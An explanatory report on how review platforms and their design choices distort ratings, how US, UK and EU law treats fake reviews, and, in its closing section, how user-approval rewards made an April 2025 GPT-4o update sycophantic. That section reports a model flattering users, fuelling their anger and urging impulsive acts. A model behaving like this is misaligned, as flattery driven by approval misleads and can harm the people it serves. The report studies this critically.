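Amazon's most profitable option is to keep the fake reviews and persuade shoppers that there aren't any. This would bring in $18.90 million, but it is the worst outcome for shoppers. Quietly removing the fakes is the best outcome for shoppers and the worst for Amazon. Compared with today's market, quiet removal would make shoppers $1.3 million better off, roughly nine times the loss to Amazon of about $0.15 million.

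Gandhi and colleagues' 2024 draft is inconsistent about whether Amazon benefits from fake reviews. In the text, they write that fakes raise total sales revenue by 0.35%, and that Amazon would lose slightly if both the fakes and shoppers' mistrust were eliminated. Their table implies the opposite, because it shows revenue about 1% lower in today's market than in one with no fakes and full trust. A second set of simulations in the appendix, which holds the number of genuine reviews fixed, also shows revenue falling, by 0.9%. The figures in the text may be left over from an earlier run. The draft also gives two figures for the average shopper's loss, 24 cents in the introduction and 15 cents in the results.

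The revised *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2025) is consistent with the table, concluding that fake reviews "ultimately harm the platform". Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li had evidently rerun the simulations, since UCLA Anderson Review's summary, *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*, reports that fakes raise dishonest sellers' unit sales by 27.2%, up from 25.4% in the draft. The summary still describes removing fake reviews without telling shoppers as the worst policy for short-run revenue. Both findings can be true because Amazon would be better off if fake reviews had never existed, but now that shoppers are suspicious, it loses money in the short run by removing them quietly.

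Making enforcement visible might help. In laboratory experiments cited by He and colleagues, flagging fake reviews without removing them increased people's trust in a platform. Banning the sellers seems worse, at least for shoppers. When Gandhi and colleagues simulated removing every product whose seller had bought fake reviews, the remaining sellers faced less competition and raised their prices by 1.5%, and shoppers were worse off overall.

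### What the simulation can't show about Amazon's motives

The simulation counts only the platform's share of sales. It leaves out Amazon's spending on investigators, its advertising revenue, its legal risk and the risk of losing customers for good. Some of these omissions make tolerance look less profitable than it is, because sellers bought more sponsored listings during their fake-review campaigns and Amazon earns money from those. Others make it look more profitable, since a shopper who gives up on Amazon after several bad purchases costs it far more than one lost commission. The simulated markets also centre on products with purchased fake reviews, so a 1% effect there would be smaller across all of Amazon.

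Amazon's conduct doesn't reveal a clear motive either. It deleted a great many reviews without telling shoppers, the policy that earns the simulated platform least, which counts against the idea that it was simply maximising short-run revenue. But it usually deleted them after the campaign had ended and the seller had made the extra sales. It also publicises how many suspected fakes it stops, which a company would do whether it wanted to restore trust cheaply or was fighting fraud in earnest.

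The delay also has an innocent explanation. A single five-star review from a verified buyer gives Amazon little evidence of fraud, and the pattern may show only after the same person has praised several suspicious products. This fits the March purge, when deletions were concentrated on particular reviewers rather than particular products. The purge shows that Amazon could act faster, at least for a few weeks. It doesn't show how many honest reviews Amazon deleted by mistake, and a high error rate would have been a good reason to stop.

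Amazon's commission is 8% in some product categories and 15% in others. To test whether Amazon has a financial motive for leaving fake reviews up, an investigator could check whether they stay up longer where the commission is higher, after accounting for how hard they are to detect. Amazon's internal records would be more direct evidence, especially any that explain why it ended the purge.

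## How do platforms tilt ratings through their own design choices?

Besides leaving purchased reviews up, a platform can shift ratings through its rules on who may post, which reviews count, how the site shows the score, and who can see what a rater wrote. Each rule usually has a legitimate purpose, so it is harder to prove that the platform meant to shift ratings than to prove that the rule shifted them.

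### Who may post

In 2011 anyone with an email address could review a hotel on TripAdvisor. Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked a night at the hotel through its site in the previous six months, so a hotelier who wanted to post a fake one had to pay for a room by credit card. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, used this difference to study faking without deciding whether any particular review was fake.

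The researchers collected reviews of 2,931 hotels in mid-sized American cities, all listed on both TripAdvisor and Expedia. Ratings averaged 3.52 stars on TripAdvisor and 3.95 on Expedia. Because differences in the sites' guests could explain that gap, the researchers checked whether the two sites differed more for hotels whose owners, or the owners of neighbouring hotels, had more to gain from fake reviews.

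A fake review helps one hotel, but getting caught can hurt every hotel the owner has. After an executive at one Irish hotel solicited positive reviews, TripAdvisor also removed reviews from other hotels in the same group. A company with 41 hotels therefore risks much more per fake than a family with one. In the study's model, the amount of fake praise a hotel posts about itself is

$$e = \frac{p}{2\,\delta\,t}$$

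where $p$ is its price, $\delta$ is the damage it suffers if caught, and $t$ is how much guests care about differences between hotels other than quality. Doubling the damage halves the fakery. Requiring a booking should work in the same direction, since it makes each fake more expensive and easier to trace.

For each hotel, Mayzlin and colleagues subtracted the share of one- and two-star reviews on Expedia from the share on TripAdvisor. This difference was 1.9 percentage points larger for hotels with another hotel within half a kilometre. In a more detailed comparison, it was 4.7 points larger for a hotel near a small owner's independent hotel than for an isolated one, or about six extra bad reviews for a typical hotel with 120 reviews. Independent hotels with small owners also had about seven more five-star reviews than chain hotels with large owners.

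The result for bad reviews is more convincing than the five-star result, which could simply mean that TripAdvisor's users like independent hotels more. To explain the bad reviews without fakes, TripAdvisor's users would have to dislike hotels that happen to be next to family-owned ones more than Expedia's users do. Accounting for the hotels' age, class and facilities roughly halved the five-star effects but left most of the neighbour effects intact. The study can't estimate the total number of fake reviews, because it only compares hotels with stronger and weaker incentives.

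TripAdvisor would not necessarily have done better by copying Expedia. The average hotel had 120 reviews on TripAdvisor and only 42 on Expedia, and a smaller sample gives a less reliable average. Suppose individual ratings typically differ from a hotel's true average by 1.2 stars. The published average would then typically be off by 0.19 stars with 42 honest reviews and by 0.11 with 120. Six fake bad reviews would lower the larger average by about 0.1, for a combined error of around 0.15. If those were the only fakes, TripAdvisor's open system would still be slightly more accurate.

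TripAdvisor had a commercial reason to keep reviewing open too. It earned 35% of its revenue by selling advertising clicks to Expedia, and more reviews presumably brought more visitors to click. The two sites had the same owner at the time, so the same corporate group had a stricter review rule on Expedia, which sold rooms, than on TripAdvisor, which sold traffic. A commercial motive could explain the difference, but so could the fact that Expedia had booking records to check and TripAdvisor mostly didn't.

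### What the filter hides

Yelp lets any registered user review a local business, then filters the reviews. Its software estimates how established each reviewer is on the site and hides reviews by users it rates too low. The hidden reviews remain on the reviewer's profile and may return to the business's page later.

In *Fake It till you make it*, Luca and Zervas (2016) found that Yelp had filtered roughly 16% of the restaurant reviews in their Boston data. They used filtered reviews as a stand-in for fraud. These reviews were more extreme than the rest, in both directions. Restaurants had more filtered reviews when they had few reviews overall or had recently received bad ones, which is also when Yasui's model predicts that sellers will fake most. Chain restaurants, which benefit less from Yelp, had fewer. When competition increased, restaurants received a larger number of suspicious negative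 reviews.

The filter was probably catching a good deal of real fraud, since hiding reviews at random wouldn't produce these patterns. Some of the patterns could have another explanation, because a restaurant with few reviews may simply attract more first-time reviewers. But Luca and Zervas also examined businesses that Yelp had caught in a sting soliciting fake reviews, and those data supported the main results.

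It could do that and still go easier on businesses that buy advertising, Yelp's main source of revenue. Four business owners accused the company of this in a lawsuit. *Levitt v. Yelp! Inc* (2014), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, sets out their allegations. Boris Levitt, who restored furniture, said that several five-star reviews vanished two days after he declined to advertise, and that his rating fell from 4.5 to 3.5 stars. Tracy Chan, a dentist, said she lost nine five-star reviews within three days of declining. She then bought advertising, and said that some five-star reviews came back within days.

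The court dismissed the case without deciding whether any of this had happened, so the ruling doesn't clear Yelp of manipulation, though people sometimes cite it that way. To claim extortion, the owners had to show either that they had a right to be free of the threatened harm or that Yelp had no right to charge for what it was selling. The judges held that no business has a right to have positive reviews appear on Yelp, and that Yelp may charge for advertising. Rearranging genuine reviews to sell advertisements would be "at most, hard bargaining". Two owners also alleged that Yelp had written bad reviews itself, but the judges found too few facts in the complaint to make that plausible. They added that a differently argued case might succeed.

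The owners' stories are also weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose 10,000 businesses turn down a sales call, and in any given week the software hides enough reviews to lower the ratings of 2% of businesses. About 200 owners will see their rating fall, by coincidence, in the week after they said no. Some others will see theirs rise just after they sign, and the thousands who notice no change have no reason to sue.

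A better test is to compare advertisers with similar businesses that don't advertise, or the same business before and after it starts paying. Researchers who compared how the filter treats advertisers and non-advertisers have not found the favouritism that owners alleged. This null result deserves some weight because punishing businesses that refuse to advertise would work as a sales tactic only if owners could see the pattern, and a pattern that clear should also show up in a large dataset. A few salespeople acting on their own would be harder to detect. According to *Levitt v. Yelp*, a commentary from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, Yelp says it keeps its sales staff and operations strictly apart.

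Yelp openly sold some influence over what customers saw first. At the time of the case, an advertiser paying $300 to $1,200 a month could move a favourite review to the top of its page and keep competitors' advertisements off it. Neither option changed the star rating.

### How the site shows the score

Fandango sells cinema tickets and publishes film ratings. In 2015 the data-journalism site FiveThirtyEight compared Fandango's ratings with those on other sites and found that Fandango was rounding up the stars it displayed. HuffPost's *Fandango's Movie Ratings Are Full Of Crap, Says FiveThirtyEight* reported that low scores were fairly common on IMDb and Rotten Tomatoes but almost absent on Fandango.

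The high scores alone don't prove much, because people who rate a film on a ticket site have mostly chosen it and paid to see it, so they are likely to enjoy it more than a professional critic would. That explains a high average, but not why the displayed stars exceed the average.

A site can inflate its ratings by always rounding them up. If a film's ratings average 3.6 on a site that displays half stars, ordinary rounding shows 3.5 and rounding up shows 4. When averages are spread evenly between the half-star marks, rounding up adds a quarter of a star on average, while ordinary rounding adds nothing. Readers who know the rule can subtract the quarter star and be about as well informed as they would be under ordinary rounding. Rounding up misleads readers who don't know the rule, especially those comparing Fandango's stars with another site's.

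Fandango's rule rounded up every film's rating, without singling out any studio. It therefore more likely benefited Fandango by increasing ticket sales generally than by promoting films from its parent company, NBCUniversal.

Fandango slightly changed its rating system soon after the analysis, according to Olteanu, who later collected ratings for 214 films from 2016 and 2017. The company may have been embarrassed, or it may have been fixing a mistake. We can't tell from the ratings whether the cause was a programming error or a deliberate policy, because both would have produced the same stars. Still, a ticket seller would probably have noticed an error sooner if it had rounded every film's rating down.

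### What raters feel free to say

A platform can also influence what people write. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) found that buyers' average ratings of sellers rose over time in five online marketplaces. Sellers may have improved, or raters may have become more lenient.

*Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), an earlier version of the research, separated the effects of greater satisfaction and lower standards on ratings in a marketplace where employers hire workers online. It used another measure of employer satisfaction to see how much of the rise in public scores greater satisfaction could explain. For example, if scores rose by 0.5 stars and greater satisfaction accounted for 0.3 stars, the remaining 0.2 stars, or 40% of the rise, would come from lower standards. The paper estimated that lower standards accounted for at least 35–45%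 of the actual rise. This is a minimum because the other measure may also have inflated a little.

Filippas and colleagues trace the leniency to raters' wish not to harm the person they are rating. If most workers have five stars, a worker with four can lose out on a job, so a mildly disappointed employer gives five. This raises the average, which makes four stars look worse and gives the next employer even more reason to give five. Eventually nearly everyone is at the top of the scale, and it is hard to tell from the ratings who is good.

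The marketplace happened to provide a good test of this explanation. It began asking employers for a private rating, hidden from the worker and future employers, alongside the public one. Employers were candid in the private ratings. When the marketplace later made this feedback public, those scores began to inflate too. Workers probably did not start improving at just that moment, so publicity is the likely cause.

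Greed is an unlikely explanation here, since the operator had made the effort to collect candid ratings. It also had a sensible reason to publish them, because employers would want to see them. But publishing candid ratings makes later ratings less candid.

Airbnb's ratings also bunch near five stars, partly because guests are polite. Andrey Fradkin and others found that a fifth of guests who privately said they wouldn't recommend a host still gave a favourable public rating, though most unhappy guests who left a rating were reasonably frank. Ratings also skew high because less happy guests seem less likely to leave reviews. In an experiment that Fradkin and David Holtz analysed, Airbnb offered guests a coupon to review places that had no reviews yet, and the extra reviews tended to be more negative than usual. The coupons had no detectable effect on total nights booked or Airbnb's revenue,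 so an operator looking only at those two measures would see little reason to keep paying for a fuller record.

Raters may also fear revenge. Sellers on eBay used to retaliate against buyers who gave them negative feedback. Research based on Saeedi's doctoral thesis found that the marketplace's overall quality improved after eBay changed its rules to prevent this. So more candid ratings can help a marketplace, though that finding alone doesn't show whether eBay made more money.

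### Why eBay gained from accuracy

The main evidence that accurate ratings can benefit a platform also comes from eBay, and it starts with buyers who leave no rating. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) notes that buyers are less willing to leave a rating after a bad experience than after a good one. Some of these dissatisfied buyers stop using the site. A Digitopoly blog post on the research, *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014), points out that when a buyer leaves this way, the bad seller's reputation is unaffected.

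Nosko and Tadelis argue in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* that buyers may judge the whole platform by a single transaction. One bad seller can therefore drive away customers who would have bought from other sellers. The bad seller bears very little of that cost, while eBay bears much more because it collects fees from all the sellers.

To find the bad sellers, Nosko and Tadelis counted the silences. eBay's usual score divided positive ratings by all ratings. Their measure, "effective percent positive", divides positive ratings by all transactions. Chicago Booth's *making bid for more accurate ebay seller profiles* gives an example of two sellers who each have 99 positive ratings and one negative:

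| | Transactions | Silent buyers | Usual score | Effective percent positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller A | 120 | 20 | 99% | 83% |
| Seller B | 150 | 50 | 99% | 66% |

Many silent buyers are content, so the 66% doesn't mean that a third of Seller B's customers were unhappy. But if contented buyers are about equally likely to stay silent whoever they buy from, Seller B's extra silence suggests that it had more unhappy buyers, which the usual score doesn't show.

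Nosko and Tadelis then ran an experiment on eBay, changing the search ranking for one group of buyers so that sellers who did well on the new measure appeared higher. These buyers were more likely to come back to the site than those who saw the ordinary ranking.

A hypothetical example shows why that matters to eBay. Suppose it earns $5 on each purchase, and a buyer who stays will make ten more. If a bad seller cuts the chance of the buyer staying from 70% to 60%, eBay loses one future purchase on average, and the lost $5 cancels its fee on the bad sale. If a better seller further down the page could have made the same sale, eBay would have kept both the fee and the future purchase.

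In Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin's model, a visitor who rejects a bad seller buys nothing, but eBay's search page can offer a better seller instead. Unlike Amazon in the simulations, eBay didn't have to persuade anyone that its ratings had become more trustworthy, because buyers could notice the improvement when the right item arrived on time.

eBay would have had trouble detecting any of this without an experiment. Its accounts would show the fee from each bad sale, but not the purchases that a disappointed buyer never made. Comparing customers of good and bad sellers would not have solved the problem, because people who buy from bad sellers may be bargain hunters or newcomers who might have left anyway. Randomly changing the search results avoids this problem because the users who see the changed results are otherwise similar to those who don't.

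The effect could also be small and still worth a lot of money. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of returning buyers from 70% to 71%, an experimenter would need about 33,000 buyers in each group. eBay could easily run a test that size, but it would be nearly impossible for an outsider. A platform could therefore lose money through inaccurate ratings for years without knowing it, if nobody there thought to run the test.

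eBay's gain came from using better information in its ranking, and it didn't need to show that information to anyone. Publishing the new measure might even have spoiled it, since sellers would have had a reason to pester contented customers for ratings until the silences stopped meaning much. An operator can therefore profit from knowing exactly which sellers are bad while the scores on public display stay as flattering as before.

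## What does the law require of review platforms, and has it worked?

A fake review can involve a seller who buys it, a broker who supplies it and a platform operator who publishes it. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union all ban sellers and brokers from dealing in fake reviews, but they place quite different requirements on operators.

| | Seller who buys reviews | Broker who supplies them | Operator who publishes them |
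|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Banned | Banned | No duty to check reviews, but may not deceive readers itself |
| United Kingdom | Banned | Banned | Must take reasonable steps against fakes and may not publish misleading ratings |
| European Union | Banned | Banned | Must state whether and how it checks that reviewers are real customers |

### The American rule

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main consumer-protection agency in the United States. Its *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) took effect on 21 October 2024. The rule bans businesses from creating or selling reviews that misrepresent the reviewer's experience, and from buying such reviews when they know or should know the reviews are false. It also bans payment for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, undisclosed reviews by a company's own managers, and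 company-run review sites falsely presented as independent.

Most of this was already illegal under Section 5 of the FTC Act, a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. But courts usually couldn't fine a first offender, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision had ended the agency's quickest way to get refunds. To get them, the FTC then typically had to win an administrative case, wait out any appeal, and prove dishonesty in a second case in federal court. Under the rule, it can seek refunds and penalties in a single lawsuit. KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the maximum penalty as $53,088 per violation.

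The rule fits the Facebook trade in Amazon reviews well. A seller who refunds only five-star reviewers is paying for a particular sentiment, so the FTC doesn't have to prove that the product was bad or that the reviewer lied. According to FTC staff, a consumer who takes the refund isn't liable. The rule also doesn't require Facebook to close the groups. The review site Trustpilot had suggested duties for social media companies, but the FTC declined to add any.

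In theory, the penalties are large enough to deter sellers, provided the FTC can find them and collect. If a seller earned $10,000 from 50 fake reviews and a court counted each review as a violation, the maximum penalty would be about $2.65 million. Even a 0.4% chance of paying that would cancel the expected profit.

### What the rule leaves to the operator

The FTC's ban on fake reviews exempts a business that is "merely engaging in consumer review hosting". A host can invite reviews and average their star ratings without losing the exemption, and FTC staff confirm that it needn't investigate whether reviews are fake. Three industry comments on the draft rule had proposed protecting hosts that have reasonable processes for finding and removing fakes, but the final exemption doesn't even require those processes.

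The FTC said it wanted to limit the rule to clearly deceptive conduct that it could show was widespread, and that platforms still bear significant responsibility for fighting fake reviews. That narrow scope is defensible for a rule with heavy penalties, but it lets an operator tolerate fake reviews and earn commission on the sales they produce without breaking the rule.

The rule does bar a business from presenting reviews of the products it sells as complete while hiding some of them for being negative. In an earlier investigation, the FTC had found that more than 4,500 merchants, all clients of the review-software company Yotpo, automatically published only four- and five-star reviews. A business may still put all the five-star reviews at the top, and it may hide reviews for other reasons if it applies the same criteria to praise and complaints. The rule would therefore probably allow Amazon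 to exclude reviews that discuss only delivery or packaging, although the FTC warns that such exclusions can still be deceptive under Section 5.

A group of state attorneys general wanted the FTC to delete the words limiting the ban to reviews hidden for their ratings or negativity, because companies would find other criteria that mostly removed negative reviews. Suppose a shop has 100 reviews, 80 of them positive, and hides every review that mentions a refund. If that removes 2 positive reviews and 12 negative ones, the positive share rises from 80% to 91%. The FTC refused because businesses have more legitimate reasons for removing reviews than any list could cover.

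This part of the rule also doesn't seem to cover Yelp, which doesn't sell the meals its users review. One member of the public asked for penalties against "pay-to-play" platforms that manipulate ratings for advertisers, a practice the business owners in *Levitt v. Yelp* had alleged. The FTC declined to address the practice in this rule.

The FTC also dropped a section on review hijacking from its draft rule. A hijacker might take a listing for a phone charger with 2,000 good reviews, replace the charger with a vacuum cleaner, and keep the reviews. The draft banned moving reviews to a "substantially different product", meaning one that differed in some important way other than colour, size, count or flavour. Businesses disputed this definition, partly because it was unclear how it applied to updated versions of a product, and the FTC decided it didn't have enough evidence to settle the matter.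 Hijacking can still violate Section 5, but the rule's penalties don't apply to it.

The FTC has also pursued operators directly under Section 5. It accused the clothing retailer Fashion Nova of holding back low ratings, the loan-comparison site LendEDU of selling places in its rankings, and the review platform Sitejabber of presenting ratings given at checkout as if buyers had already received the product. The new rule clearly covers a retailer that conceals low ratings of its own clothes. But its section on fake independence applies to companies that review their own products, so it wouldn't cover a site that sells rankings of other companies' loans.

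### Section 230

An older law also protects American operators. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users write. If a customer invents a story about rats in a restaurant's kitchen, the restaurant can sue the customer, but usually not Yelp.

There is a good argument for this. If a review earns a site 10 cents and a lawsuit would cost it $50,000, the site would do best to delete any review with more than a 1 in 500,000 chance of provoking one. Businesses could then remove honest criticism by threatening to sue, and ratings would become less accurate.

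The shield covers other people's words, not the operator's own. In the FTC's view, a business isn't presenting third-party content when it writes and displays fake reviews or uses a customer's false praise as advertising. By the same logic, a site that falsely promises "we publish every review" is responsible for that promise. The shield therefore protects an operator more when it merely leaves bad data up than when it makes a false statement about how it handles the data.

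### Britain puts a duty on the publisher

The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 goes further. Since April 2025 it has required businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to prevent and remove fake ones. According to *Fake and misleading reviews*, a March 2026 announcement by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the banned practices also include hiding negative reviews and publishing misleading star ratings. The CMA can decide that a company has broken the law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court.

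The fine depends on the company's size rather than the number of fake reviews. Pasta Evangelists, a food company now under investigation, reported turnover of £33.2 million in 2024, which would put its maximum fine at about £3.3 million. A large platform that tolerates a few thousand fakes risks a far larger fine than a small seller that buys them, which makes sense if the aim is to change the platform's behaviour.

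The CMA opened its first five review cases under the Act in March 2026, and three of the companies involved handle other businesses' ratings:

- **Autotrader and Feefo.** The CMA is examining whether one-star reviews moderated by Feefo, a review company, failed to appear on the car-sales site Autotrader or count towards its star ratings. If a dealer had 45 five-star reviews and 5 one-star reviews, leaving out the latter would raise its average from 4.6 to 5.0.
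- **Just Eat.** The question is whether the food-delivery platform's own rating system inflated the stars of certain restaurants and grocers.

The other two cases concern businesses that may have boosted their own ratings. The CMA is investigating whether the funeral company Dignity asked staff to write positive reviews, and whether Pasta Evangelists offered undisclosed discounts for five-star reviews. It hasn't concluded that any of the five companies broke the law.

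The Just Eat case may become the best test of whether the law applies to an operator's design choices. The platform's published star ratings could mislead even if every review were genuine. In the United States, an investigator would probably have to bring a similar case under Section 5, because the FTC's rule doesn't cover how a platform calculates its averages.

Google and Amazon had already promised changes in 2025, after investigations that the CMA began under older law, according to TLT's *CMA steps up its crackdown on fake and misleading reviews*. Google signed undertakings in January that commit it to improving how it tackles fake reviews and to sanctioning businesses that benefit from them, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). The CMA describes the two companies' changes as stronger detection and removal, tougher sanctions for repeat offenders and easier ways to report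 fakes. Sanctions on sellers matter at Amazon because it has tended to delete purchased reviews only after the seller has made the extra sales. Sellers have less reason to buy reviews if they expect to lose more than the reviews themselves.

### Europe asks for an explanation

EU law relies more on disclosure. Since May 2022, a business that shows consumer reviews has had to say whether and how it checks that the reviewers bought or used the product. A business that does no checking can comply by saying so. One that claims its reviews come from real customers must have taken reasonable steps to check.

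The explanation can be accurate without telling a shopper much, because the marketplace doesn't have to publish its error rate. A marketplace that passes 10% of bad sellers as good and one that passes 30% could both truthfully write that they use machine learning and human investigators.

The European Commission and national authorities have checked how sites handle reviews, but not since the duty began. Wired-Gov's *Protecting consumers from misleading reviews* (2022) reports a screening of 223 major websites by authorities in 26 EU countries, Iceland and Norway. For 144 of the sites, nearly two thirds, the authorities couldn't confirm that the business was doing enough to ensure that reviews were authentic. According to the announcement's headline, 55% of the sites violated EU law.

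The authorities looked at what the sites did and disclosed, so the 55% figure doesn't show that those sites had many fake reviews or wrong ratings. A site with sloppy procedures may still have mostly honest reviewers. The screening took place in 2021, so it is best used as a baseline for measuring the effect of the new duty. The European Commission's list of sweeps, which runs to 2025, doesn't include a second one on consumer reviews.

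### What enforcement has achieved

American enforcement began slowly. The FTC's first public step came in December 2025, fourteen months after the rule took effect, when it sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. KJK says the letters concerned conduct such as paying employees to collect five-star reviews from friends and family. In May 2026 the Illinois attorney general and the Justice Department, which was acting on a notification from the FTC, sued Premium Home Service and its owner. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* reports that the complaint seeks civil penalties under the rule and partly concerns the truthfulness of the company's own reviews.

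The FTC also retreated in one case that involved AI. In 2024 it accused Rytr, a writing-software company, of offering a tool that generated consumer reviews, and Rytr settled. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that the agency later cancelled the settlement order on its own initiative, an exceptionally rare move. Fake reviews written by AI remain illegal under the rule, but the reversal suggests that the FTC has become less willing to pursue companies that only supply the software.

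In Britain, all five review cases were still open in mid-October 2026. By then the CMA had settled seven of the eight pricing cases it opened in November 2025, according to *Direct consumer enforcement* by Emma Cochrane, its head of consumer protection (Cochrane, 2026). The CMA opened the review cases four months later, and they may also be harder to investigate. Anyone can see a hidden fee by going through the checkout, but showing that a platform left out one-star reviews requires the platform's records.

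The best evidence that the rules have changed behaviour comes from British warning letters. The CMA examined more than 100 businesses that publish reviews and wrote to 54 of them with advice on complying with the law. It says that 90% of them, or about 49 firms, made changes in response. The letters were about specific problems, so they probably caused many of the changes, though some firms may have been preparing for the new law anyway. The 90% includes firms that made any change, from labelling paid reviews to rebuilding fraud detection, and neither of these necessarily made the ratings more accurate.

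*Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, a campaign group, describes markets for fake Amazon and Google reviews that still operate openly, often through Facebook. The new laws therefore haven't closed the market, but this evidence doesn't show whether they have reduced it, because there might have been more fake reviews without them.

The largest figures for the American rule's benefits are forecasts and don't measure what it has achieved. The FTC predicted benefits to consumers of $67 billion to $270 billion over ten years, discounting future benefits at 3% a year, and one-time compliance costs of at most $0.87 billion. A member of the public objected that the agency had assumed the rule would eliminate all losses from false reviews. The objection is sound, but it doesn't much affect the case for the rule. Even on the FTC's lowest estimate of the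 benefits, $57 billion at a 7% discount rate, the rule would pay for itself if it achieved about 1.5% of that amount.

These official results lack good evaluations of rating quality. A researcher could provide part of that evidence by repeating Mayzlin and colleagues' hotel study on British hotels before and after April 2025, with hotels in another country for comparison. If the law reduced faking, the number of extra five-star reviews that independent hotels receive on open review sites should have fallen more in Britain than in the other country. A before-and-after comparison of Britain alone would be less convincing because AI has made fake reviews cheaper to write and harder to recognise over the same period.

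### Which duties change the operator's calculation?

Penalties on sellers help people who read the platform's reviews, but they don't change what the operator gains by ignoring fake ones. A legal duty to take reasonable steps against fake reviews does change the operator's incentive, if the operator expects to be penalized for neglecting it.

Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin's model gives a sense of how large that expected cost must be. In the earlier example, the platform wouldn't pay 0.03 per visit for a fraud team that buyers would have gained from. If buyers adjust so that the mix of sellers stays steady, paying for the team would lose the platform 0.009 per visit, about 1.5% of its revenue. The threat of a fine of 10% of annual turnover would offset that loss if the platform thought it had a 15% chance each year of paying it. If buyers instead toss a coin when they see a bad label, the platform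 would lose 0.0315 per visit, and the chance would have to be nearly 50%. So even a very large maximum fine may not be enough if the regulator rarely catches anyone.

Catching an operator depends on records that only the operator has, and here the laws on reviews are weakest. One member of the public proposed that companies keep and periodically disclose a count of the reviews they suppress at each star level, with reasons. If a site had hidden 4% of its five-star reviews and 30% of its one-star reviews, an investigator would know where to look. The gap wouldn't prove bias, since competitors do post fake complaints, but the site would have to explain it. The FTC chose not to include the requirement. (The EU separately requires the largest platforms to commission outside audits under its Digital Services Act.)

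Requiring operators to disclose their methods is a weaker substitute. It can deter an operator from lying about its checks, and it may embarrass an operator that does no checks. But in de Cornière and Taylor's model, disclosure reduces bias because users learn how biased the advice is, and they can't learn that from a description of a fraud-detection system. These rules also don't require an operator to publish the best information it has. eBay could comply with all of them while using its count of buyers who left no feedback to rank sellers and showing shoppers only the more flattering score.

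### Does any of this cover feedback that trains AI?

The American rule almost certainly doesn't cover the feedback that AI labs collect. The FTC defines a consumer review as a consumer's evaluation that appears on a website or platform dedicated at least partly to receiving and displaying such evaluations. When a user gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up, the lab receives the evaluation but doesn't publish it. A paid annotator's comparison of two answers also stays inside the lab, and the annotator isn't acting as a consumer. The FTC took a similar position on social media. A consumer group asked it to cover fake engagement that influences a platform's algorithm but isn't visible to the public, and the agency decided that such engagement was outside the rule's scope.

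Votes on a public AI leaderboard are closer to reviews, because the leaderboard collects people's judgements of a product and publishes the result. A lab that paid visitors to vote for its model might break the ban on buying positive reviews, although a court would have to decide whether a vote between two unnamed models counts as a review. The leaderboard's operator could probably rely on the exemption for hosts.

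General consumer law can apply to a lab's public statements. When Meta launched Muse, its personal AI agent, in the UK on 24 November 2026, the CMA (2026) repeated that consumer law applies to AI products, and that what companies tell customers must not mislead them or omit key information. A lab that advertised its chatbot as trained only on feedback from independent experts, when it had used thumbs-up ratings from users, could breach that principle, or Section 5 in the United States. A regulator might also argue that a lab omits key information if it doesn't tell users that it trains its assistant to favour answers that earn the lab money, but that would be a new use of the law.

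Apart from laws written specifically for AI, a lab's main legal risk is making a false claim about its feedback. The review rules don't require a lab to check whether its raters are genuine, keep a record of the judgements it discards, or disclose how much weight it gives to pleasing the user.

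## Do commercial pressures shape what chatbots learn from their users?

AI labs rarely disclose how much their training rewards a chatbot for pleasing users. One of the few detailed accounts concerns an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI released the update in April 2025 and withdrew it within days because the model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

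### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. For each update, its engineers tested many small training changes separately and then combined them. The April update changed how the model used feedback, recent data and memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations). It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

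In an early assessment, OpenAI said that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers and that memory can make sycophancy worse.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update gave good results, but none of the tests it used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. A small number of users also tried the update in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

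The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model's behavior was a problem, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had written that its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it in the new version. If they are right, the warning was more specific than OpenAI's account suggests.

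The version that OpenAI restored, from late March, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI didn't restore an earlier version because that would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding.

### How small changes add up to flattery

Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on quality and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval carries a share $w$ of the total weight, the honest answer scores $0.8 - 0.4w$ overall and the flattering one scores $0.5 + 0.4w$. The two are equal at $w = 0.375$, so training favours the flattering answer once approval carries more than 37.5% of the weight.

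Now suppose a lab starts with 70 points of weight on quality and 30 on approval. Its engineers propose two changes, each of which adds 10 points to approval:

| | Approval's share of the weight | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 30.0% | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Either change alone | 36.4% | 0.655 | 0.645 |
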